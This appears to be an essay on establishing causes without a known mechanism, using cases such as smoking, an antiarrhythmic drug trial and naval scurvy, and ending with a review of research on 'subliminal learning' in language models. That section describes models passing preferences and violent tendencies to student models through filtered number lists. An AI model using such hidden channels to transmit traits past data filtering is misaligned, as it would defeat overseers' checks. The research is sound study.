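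Researchers had some evidence about how smoking causes lung cancer by 1953, when Ernst Wynder and colleagues painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice and 44% of the animals developed cancer. But results from mouse skin may not apply to human lungs, and another group didn't show until 1996 that a chemical from smoke damages a cancer-preventing gene at the same places where lung tumours often have mutations. Doll later defended calling smoking "a cause" of lung cancer, and thought "the cause" was an expression for discussing the mechanism.

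Wilde (2024), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, thinks that this history is a plausible counterexample to the thesis. By 1962 the Royal College of Physicians had considered and rejected the idea of a shared genetic cause, and had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. It suggested educational campaigns and restrictions on smoking in public places. Wilde argues that these measures would have been inappropriate if the link had not been established, since a mistaken campaign wastes money and reduces public trust in the government. This part of his argument is not very strong, because a campaign costs little compared with thousands of deaths a year, and the College could have justified one as a precaution. The College's stated conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer is better evidence for his reading.

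Gillies draws a more modest conclusion from the same history, weakening the thesis so that it requires an established correlation and only a plausible mechanism. He thinks that Doll and Richard Peto had established by 1976 that smoking causes lung cancer, although the mechanism was then only plausible. He counts a mechanism as plausible if general background knowledge supports it, even if nobody has tested that particular mechanism. In 1976 scientists knew that smoke contains many chemicals, that some of these would reach the lungs, and that certain chemicals cause tumours.

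Wilde sees a problem with this. If "smoking causes lung cancer" implies that a mechanism exists, then anyone who has established the causal claim has also established that there is a mechanism. It seems that nobody could establish the cause while the mechanism remained merely plausible. His solution is that researchers need an established correlation and a plausible mechanism before they can make the causal claim. Once these have justified the claim, researchers have also established that some mechanism exists, because the claim implies it. The owner of the burgled house similarly infers from the missing television that there was a burglar, and from this that the burglar had a way in.

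This removes most of the disagreement between Williamson and his critics, at least where the comparative evidence is very good. Both sides can agree that a real cause works through some mechanism, and that researchers may discover the cause before the mechanism. They still have to decide how plausible a mechanism must be at the outset, and how much a plausible mechanism should count when the comparative evidence is poor.

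### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s doctors had what looked like an excellent mechanism for preventing sudden death. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. Many doctors therefore prescribed such drugs on the following reasoning:

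drug → fewer extra beats → fewer deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the last step. The researchers first gave each patient a drug and accepted only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then assigned patients at random to continue with the drug or take a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues published the full results for encainide and flecainide in 1991:

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
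|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

Over an average of ten months, the drugs had more than doubled the death rate, or one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Howick cites an estimate that such drugs killed more people every year than died in action during the entire Vietnam War. Any such estimate depends on how many people took the drugs and how closely they resembled the patients in the trial, but the number of deaths was surely large.

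The reasoning had some support at each step, since the drugs did suppress the extra beats and the beats were associated with a higher risk of death. But the beats could have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death, in which case suppressing them would not help. The drugs could also affect the heart in other ways, and they are now known to cause dangerous rhythms themselves. Howick thinks this second problem is common, because nobody can list everything a drug will do in the body.

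Howick cites the antiarrhythmic drugs as one reason to rank good trials above reasoning from mechanisms. Williamson replies that such cases support his thesis, under which a mechanism can't establish a cause without a correlation. Both are right, since nobody had shown before the trial that patients on the drugs lived longer. But the trial is also a warning for people who would rather start with effects. Doctors had established a large, repeatable effect on heartbeats when they needed to establish an effect on deaths.

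The trial's organisers also discovered the harm before they could explain it. They stopped giving patients the two drugs in 1989 because too many were dying, without waiting to find out how the drugs killed them.

### How much plausibility should count

In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal, including biological plausibility. He said that plausibility was helpful but that researchers could not demand it, because what seems plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day. He cited a nineteenth-century essayist who did not know that lice carry typhus and whose example of a ridiculous inference was a traveller who catches typhus on an emigrant ship and blames the vermin on the bodies of the sick.

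Stomach ulcers are a more recent example. Doctors understood in detail how acid damages the stomach lining, and many thought that bacteria could not survive in the acid. They were therefore sceptical when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed in the 1980s that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was responsible for many ulcers. Broadbent points out that acid does cause ulcers, so the accepted mechanism was incomplete rather than false, but it made a better explanation look impossible.

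But sometimes a lack of plausibility should count heavily against a causal claim. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici published a randomised trial of prayer for 3,393 patients with bloodstream infections. Someone said a short prayer for half of them in 2000, four to ten years after they had been in hospital. Those patients had had shorter fevers and hospital stays than the others, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.01 respectively. Leibovici wrote, apparently in jest, that the results proved an effect.

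Howick would reject the result without mentioning mechanisms. Mortality did not differ significantly between the groups, the median stay differed by only one day, and it is unclear whether Leibovici chose the other outcomes in advance. These are good criticisms, but they do not explain why we reject the result so confidently. Most people would still suspect a mistake or fraud in a larger trial with none of these faults. Williamson's better explanation is that well-confirmed science rules out any mechanism by which a prayer could shorten a fever that ended years earlier.

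The calculation used earlier for a claim with a 1% chance of being true also applies here. If a positive result multiplies the odds by 16, a claim that starts at one in a million rises to only about 16 in a million. Williamson is wary of this approach because people can disagree about the starting odds. But they can also disagree about what established science rules out, so his own approach needs a similar judgement.

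An effect that nobody can explain therefore differs from one that contradicts well-tested theories. In 1847, no well-tested theory ruled out a poison on doctors' hands. But people can confuse the two kinds of claim, as many doctors did with *H. pylori* when they treated a reasonable guess about bacteria as if it were as well established as the direction of time. People can correct such mistakes by demanding more evidence and accepting it when it comes.

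### Drugs approved without a known mechanism

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug works, but the manufacturer does not have to show how it works. Under FDA rules, a prescription drug's label has a subsection on mechanism of action, where the manufacturer must disclose if the mechanism is unknown. Lithium's label states that its mechanism in treating bipolar disorder is unknown, and the label of levetiracetam, a common epilepsy drug, states that its precise mechanism is unknown.

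The FDA still considers mechanisms. Its 2023 draft guidance says that evidence about a drug's mechanism can help confirm the result of a single good trial, when the agency might otherwise ask for two. Manufacturers must also test new drugs for toxicity in the laboratory and in animals. The agency's position is closest to the intermediate view, except that it does not normally accept evidence of a mechanism in place of a comparison.

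### When to act on the effect alone

Doctors and governments often have to act before anyone has established a cause in Williamson's demanding sense, and he allows for this. Let p be the probability that an action works, b the benefit if it does, and c the cost of taking it, including any harm. On average, acting is worthwhile if

p × b > c.

Suppose that a sceptic in 1847 had given Semmelweis only a 10% chance of being right about handwashing. If Semmelweis was right, washing might save about 8 women in every 100, so the expected gain was 0.8 lives per hundred births. Washing took a few minutes and made some hands sore, so the sceptic should have done it. He could still have doubted the theory and kept testing it.

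The formula is harder to use when c is uncertain. For the heart drugs, doctors might have counted only the price of the tablets and some side effects in c, and left out the largest harm, which was death. A treatment should count as low risk only if somebody has looked for harm, including in the outcomes that matter most. Broadbent gives the example of beta blockers, another type of heart drug, given after surgery. They seemed to reduce deaths from heart attacks, but later studies found that they increased deaths overall, partly by causing strokes.

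Good comparative evidence raises p, but not every comparison is good. Fiorentino and Dammann suggest checking the size of the association, whether chance could explain it, whether the supposed cause came first, whether known confounders or biases could explain it, and whether the people studied resemble those whom the claim is about. Hormone replacement therapy shows how a comparison can fail. A study of about 6,000 women found that those who took hormones had lower mortality from nearly every cause except cancer. Other studies agreed, and there was a good mechanism, since oestrogen was thought to improve blood fats and relax blood vessels. But Howick points out that women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. Taking hormones can hardly protect women from homicide, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. In 2002 a large randomised trial found more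 heart disease, strokes and breast cancer among women who took hormones, which showed that both the earlier comparisons and the proposed mechanism had misled doctors.

A large effect makes such mistakes less likely, for the reason Cornfield gave, and also increases b. Delay matters most when people are dying in the meantime. Some newborn babies cannot get enough oxygen because their lungs are immature, and in the 1970s doctors began to oxygenate their blood with a machine outside the body. Early observations suggested that this raised survival from about 20% to about 80%. Researchers still ran several randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson thinks the trials were unnecessary, because the effect was so large and doctors understood the machine so well. Only the first reason applies to an unexplained effect. A team that ran a trial could reduce the number of deaths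 by stopping it as soon as the difference was clear.

Bradford Hill also thought the evidence required should depend on the action. Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, since a mistaken restriction would do little harm. Fair evidence might justify replacing a suspect oil in a factory. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or the fats and sugar they like.

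The case for acting is also strongest when the new use is close to the conditions of the test. Williamson argues that applying a result to less similar conditions usually requires evidence that the same mechanism operates there. Chlorine washing was very likely to work in the next maternity ward. The hormone trial was a less certain guide for women in their fifties, because many of its participants were over 60 and some researchers think the therapy protects younger women's hearts.

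## Carrying an unexplained effect to new conditions

The hormone trial's results were hard to apply to women in their fifties because nobody knew which features of its older participants had mattered. Any unexplained effect raises the same difficulty, because people who don't know how a factor works can't say which background conditions it needs, or even which part of it produces the effect. A treatment may succeed for decades and then fail after a change that looked trivial, as happened to the British navy with scurvy.

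### Lemons in the Royal Navy

Scurvy makes gums bleed and old wounds reopen, and it eventually kills. Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* traces reliable records of the disease back to the Crusades. Nobody knew before the twentieth century that it comes from a lack of vitamin C, which the body needs to make the protein that holds skin, bone and blood vessels together.

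In May 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS Salisbury, picked twelve sailors with similar symptoms, gave them the same basic diet and divided them into pairs. Five pairs each got a different treatment: cider, drops of dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, or a paste of garlic, mustard seed and horseradish. The two men in the sixth pair each ate two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of them was fit for duty and the other was well enough to nurse the rest. *Real World Evidence Versus Randomised Controlled Trials* says that both men recovered and looked after the others, which slightly overstates what Lind reported.

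Lind's trial was weak evidence for the cure, though popular histories often say that he had proved it and that the navy ignored him for half a century. The evidence came from only two men, and Lind himself gave the trial only a few paragraphs in a treatise of more than 400 pages (1753). He thought that damp sea air caused scurvy by blocking perspiration. He also wasn't the first to recommend citrus. According to the review *Scurvy*, the military doctor Johann Kramer had written in 1735 that ships should carry sauerkraut, and that crews with scurvy should hurry to Portugal for orange juice.

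Fresh fruit rots on a long voyage, so Lind suggested heating the juice for hours until it thickened into a syrup. This first attempt to carry the effect from his sickbay to the open ocean removed much of the vitamin C responsible for it, because heat and air destroy the vitamin.

James Cook's success against scurvy made it less clear what prevented the disease. *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy* recounts that he lost nobody to it between 1772 and 1775, and that the Royal Society gave him its Copley Medal for this. But Cook had tried nearly everything at once, including sauerkraut, malt extract, clean quarters and fresh plants wherever he landed, so nobody could tell which had helped. He praised the malt, which contains almost no vitamin C, and had a low opinion of the citrus syrup.

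In 1794 HMS Suffolk sailed to India in 23 weeks without stopping, with lemon juice in the men's daily grog, and arrived without a serious case of scurvy. The physician Gilbert Blane then persuaded the Admiralty to supply lemon juice to the fleet, beginning in 1795, and scurvy soon became rare. *Influence of Scurvy upon Maritime History* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1940) cites Robert Finlayson, a naval surgeon of the time, who reported that experienced officers believed Britain could not have kept up its blockade of France without the lemon juice.

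### From lemons to limes

In the 1860s the navy switched from lemons, which it bought mostly from the Mediterranean, to limes from the West Indies. BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge* explains that people expected limes to work better because they were more acidic, which made the change look safe. The navy also had a commercial reason to switch, since British colonies grew the limes. Few people noticed the change, because sailors and officials had long called lemon juice "lime juice".

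Lind's own trial was evidence against the acid theory, because neither vinegar nor sulphuric acid had cured anyone. But lemons contain both acid and the vitamin, so some seventy years of success with them had not shown which one worked.

*The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) reports that the new juice, lime, was about a quarter as potent against scurvy as lemon when both were fed fresh to animals. One monkey developed severe scurvy on 5 cubic centimetres of lime juice a day and recovered on the same amount of lemon. Chemical measurements show a smaller gap. The US Department of Agriculture's food tables give about 39 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of raw lemon juice and 30 mg for lime. In a British experiment of the 1940s, about 10 mg a day was enough to protect volunteers from scurvy, a figure we can compare with the vitamin C in a typical ration of one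 ounce of juice.

| Fresh juice | Vitamin C per 100 g | Vitamin C in a daily ounce |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 39 mg | 11 mg |
| Lime, by the modern tables | 30 mg | 9 mg |
| Lime, if a quarter as strong as lemon | 10 mg | 3 mg |

The two figures for lime may differ because the varieties differ and because feeding tests are imprecise. On either figure the ration left no margin, since even fresh lemon juice supplied barely enough, and the juice on board was not fresh. Heat, air, light and contact with copper all break the vitamin down, and the juice was stored for months. The ships that searched for John Franklin's lost Arctic expedition around 1850 carried lemon juice, yet their medical records contain many cases of scurvy, and the way manufacturers prepared that juice would have weakened it. The popular story that lemons worked and limes didn't is therefore too simple. The fruit was one of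 several things that varied, and nobody was keeping track of any of them.

Not knowing why lemon juice worked did little harm as long as the navy kept buying much the same product. It became dangerous when the navy changed the product and had no way to check the replacement. Nobody noticed the problem for years because steamships had shortened voyages and crews ate fresh food in port, so most sailors would have stayed free of scurvy even if their ration did nothing to prevent it.

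### The Nares expedition

In 1875 George Nares took two ships north to try to reach the North Pole. The crews spent the winter in the ice near Ellesmere Island, far from any fresh food, and in the spring of 1876 the sledge parties began to collapse with scurvy. About half of the roughly 120 men fell ill and several died. Nares brought the expedition home that autumn.

A committee of inquiry blamed Nares for leaving lime juice out of the sledge rations. He rejected this. Freeze Frame, an archive of polar photographs, reports that diaries show some sledge parties did take juice, and attributes its weakness to processing in large copper pans. Crews had sometimes left it behind because it was hard to store and serve below freezing. But scurvy had also broken out on the ships, among men who had never stopped drinking their ration. The committee seems to have been so sure of lime juice that it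 took an outbreak as evidence that somebody hadn't drunk it, which meant that no outbreak could count against the juice.

Polar explorers had stronger reasons for doubt. On Frederick Jackson's expedition to Franz Josef Land in the 1890s, men who stayed on the ship took lime juice, ate preserved meat and got scurvy. Those on shore ate fresh bear meat and stayed healthy without the juice. Fresh meat contains a little vitamin C, which preserving destroys, but Jackson's observations fitted the theory that badly tinned meat contains a poison just as well. *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* (2011) describes this as one of two main theories around 1900, along with a lack of fruit and vegetables. Some doctors still blamed dirt and damp, and Almroth Wright, a British bacteriologist, proposed that the blood became too acid.

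*The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) calls the belief in vegetable food and lime juice a long-standing "article of medical faith" and quotes a standard textbook in its support, so the cure was not exactly forgotten, though BlueSci's title implies it was. The people who doubted the cure most had watched lime juice fail. They were right that their juice didn't work, but they wrongly concluded that citrus had never cured scurvy.

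In 1907, while studying beriberi, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich found a way to test whether a food prevents scurvy. They fed guinea pigs on grain and bread, and the animals developed a disease very like human scurvy, which fresh cabbage or lemon juice prevented. Their choice of animal was lucky, because most mammals make their own vitamin C, but guinea pigs, like people, cannot. Researchers could now measure the strength of a juice in weeks without waiting for an Arctic expedition, and the 1918 comparison used tests of this kind. Transferring the cure safely required a test for the active ingredient, and researchers had one 25 years before chemists identified that ingredient as vitamin C in 1932.

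### Whether a shared mechanism can carry a result across

The navy changed the medicine but kept treating the same kind of patient. It is more common to apply a result about the same treatment to a different population, as when doctors give a drug to people older or sicker than those in the trial, or when regulators judge a chemical by its effects on rats. Williamson wants evidence of a shared mechanism before anyone takes this step. If researchers have established that A causes B in rats, and have good evidence that people have a similar mechanism, then the result in rats supports a link between A and B in people even if the human studies are weak. The alternative, he says, is to combine excellent studies of the source population with poor ones of the target, which applies the lower standard to the claim about the target, the one that matters.

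His examples come from the International Agency for Research on Cancer. The agency classed benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in smoke, as a cause of human cancer, although it found no human studies that measured both exposure to the chemical and cancer. It relied on evidence that the chemical causes tumours in animals and that the steps by which it does so also occur in people. The agency did not class limonene, a substance in citrus peel, as a cause of human cancer, because limonene gives male rats kidney tumours through a protein that only male rats have.

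The philosopher Daniel Steel describes an objection to this kind of reasoning, which he calls the extrapolator's circle:

1. To apply a result from rats to people, we must know that the two are alike in every respect that affects the result.
2. To know that, we must already know whether A causes B in people.
3. If we know that, we don't need the rats.

Steel answers that we can compare mechanisms without observing the whole effect in both populations. Researchers work out the mechanism in the animal, then check only the stages where people are most likely to differ. For example, most mammals make vitamin C in a series of steps, but guinea pigs and humans lack a working enzyme for the last one. A biologist who knows this can check another species for the enzyme to predict whether it will get scurvy, without having to deprive any animals of vitamin C.

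This breaks the circle, but the comparison can still give the wrong answer. The agency lowered its rating of DEHP, a plastic softener, in 2000, when the chemical's effect on rodent livers seemed irrelevant to people, and raised it again in 2011 after researchers found other routes to cancer. A second mechanism can also cancel the effect of the first. In experiments first published in 1913, Nikolai Anitschkow showed that cholesterol in food damages rabbits' arteries, and he later gave good evidence that people have the same mechanism. But rats fed such a diet did not get the disease, probably because something else in their bodies counteracts it, and nobody could yet say whether people were more like rabbits or rats. Howick and colleagues doubt that we usually know enough about mechanisms to rely on them for this purpose.

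Steel's method has a more basic limit for an unexplained effect, because it starts with a mechanism researchers have already worked out. Williamson mentions weaker methods that need fewer details, such as inferring that two species may share a mechanism because they share an ancestor, or that an effect found in many different settings will probably hold in another. The economist and philosopher Francesco Guala adds that large parts of a mechanism can stay unknown if there are good reasons to think they are the same in both places. Without a mechanism, most of those reasons have to come from testing the effect under different conditions.

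### Subliminal learning

Researchers have tested an odd effect in language models quite thoroughly under new conditions. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues, who called the effect subliminal learning, told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The number lists were enough to produce the effect, though nobody could see anything about owls in them. Violent tendencies could pass between models too.

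The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student were different models. Among the OpenAI models in the study, the main exception was a pair that had started from the same initial weights. This suggested that the numbers carried traces that affected only a network with nearly the same weights as the teacher. If the lists had contained a hidden message about owls that any capable model could decode, a different model should have picked it up too.

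Cloud and colleagues supported this with a proof, which is short in a simplified form. Let θ be the weights that both models start from, and suppose that acquiring a trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about JΔ, where J lists how much each output changes with each weight. Now train the student, which still has weights θ, to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. One small step of size η changes its weights by

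Δₛ = η JᵀJΔ.

To see whether the student has moved towards the teacher, take the product of the two changes:

Δ·Δₛ = η |JΔ|².

Because a square cannot be negative, the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about, and usually moves the student some way towards it. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the proof no longer applies. Losing this guarantee does not show that a trait cannot pass between different models.

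The proof also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through training, but the owl teacher had only been given an instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) address this gap in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that such an instruction acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated its lists, students acquired almost none of the trait. They then used two models, Qwen and OLMo, to study why the effect doesn't transfer between models. Adding a trait vector to a model made it better at predicting its own trait-influenced numbers, but OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

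The effect also depended on the training method and the opening instructions. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, an efficient training method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. The effect varied greatly with the correction's rank, which sets its size, and vanished when they trained all the weights. A Qwen student that had learned to like wolves said so 50.4% of the time when its opening instructions matched those used in training, but only 12.9% of the time without them, close to the 8.9% of an untrained model. In this report's terms, "artefact" is too strong, because the trait did pass from teacher to student, though under narrower background conditions than anyone had realised.

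That boundary did not hold either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M, and the trait still passed. They also varied what made the teacher and student "the same model". Some pairs shared initial weights, others shared the order of the training data, and some shared neither. They counted the students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student did.

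| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance would very rarely produce so many successes in any row. Sharing initial weights is therefore not necessary, although it makes the effect much larger. Some caution is warranted because the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after such long training that the students got worse at ordinary language.

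In studies of larger models, the effect shrinks sharply when the teacher and student are different models, but results differ on whether it reaches zero. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tried to pass on a skill, counting letters, through answers to unrelated questions. The skill transferred to another copy of the same Qwen model but not to a Nemotron model, which scored 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

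An effect can also fail to transfer between two models for more than one reason. Tang and colleagues found that the ability to pass on a trait and the ability to pick one up develop separately. One partly trained version of Pythia was a good teacher but a poor student, so testing it only as a student would have suggested that the effect hardly existed there. The signal may also differ between models. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that kept only how often each number appeared, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92% of the preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36%. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' preferences without a teacher by training them on random numbers, leaving out those that pushed against the chosen animal. The numbers that worked varied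 between models, and even between versions that differed only in their random starting point and data order.

The boundary Cloud and colleagues drew between different models was too sharp, but it was still useful in finding the explanation. Because of it, researchers looked at what two copies of a model share, which accounts for most of the effect's size. But Blank and colleagues set out to explain why the trait does not cross between different models, and a few months later others showed that it sometimes does.

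### Finding the limits before the mechanism

Someone who wants to use an unexplained effect elsewhere should deliberately vary the conditions, including those that seem irrelevant. The navy's juice might have differed from Lind's fruit in four ways: the kind of fruit, heating, contact with copper, and months of storage. Testing every combination would take 16 trials. Starting with all four changes together is quicker. If the juice still works, one trial is enough to show it for that combination. If it fails, the experimenter restores the original conditions one at a time until it works again, or several together if no single one is enough.

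Each test must also be one that the treatment could fail. If an effect has held in all n of the varied conditions tested, it may still fail in up to about 3/n of similar conditions, at 95% confidence. After thirty successes, that is up to one in ten. But fresh food prevents scurvy on its own, so even a thousand voyages with fresh food in every port would provide almost no evidence that lime juice can protect a crew through a winter in the ice.

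Tests cannot distinguish between features that always occur together, a limit that also applies to causal scrubbing. Joshi and colleagues, who want interpretability researchers to state the conditions under which their findings should transfer, give the example of texts whose sentiment and topic always change together. Similarly, tests of citrus juice against scurvy could not separate the effect of acid from that of vitamin C until someone tried vinegar, which is acidic but contains no vitamin C.

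Where the effect stops, researchers should record how small it has become and the smallest effect they could have detected. A student model that never names the cat in 200 answers might still name it 1.5% of the time. If the result is reported as "less than 2% after training on 10,000 examples" rather than "no transfer between models", readers can see that a million examples might give another result.

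Until someone can identify or at least measure the active part, it is safest to keep the original preparation and to compare any substitute with it directly. The navy could have gone on buying lemons, or sent lemon juice on one of Nares's ships and lime juice on the other. For a language model, the preparation includes the exact starting weights, the training method and the instructions. Suppose a company trains its model on another model's output and relies on the difference between the two models to keep unwanted traits out. It would need to test that pair with the amount and kind of data it plans to use.
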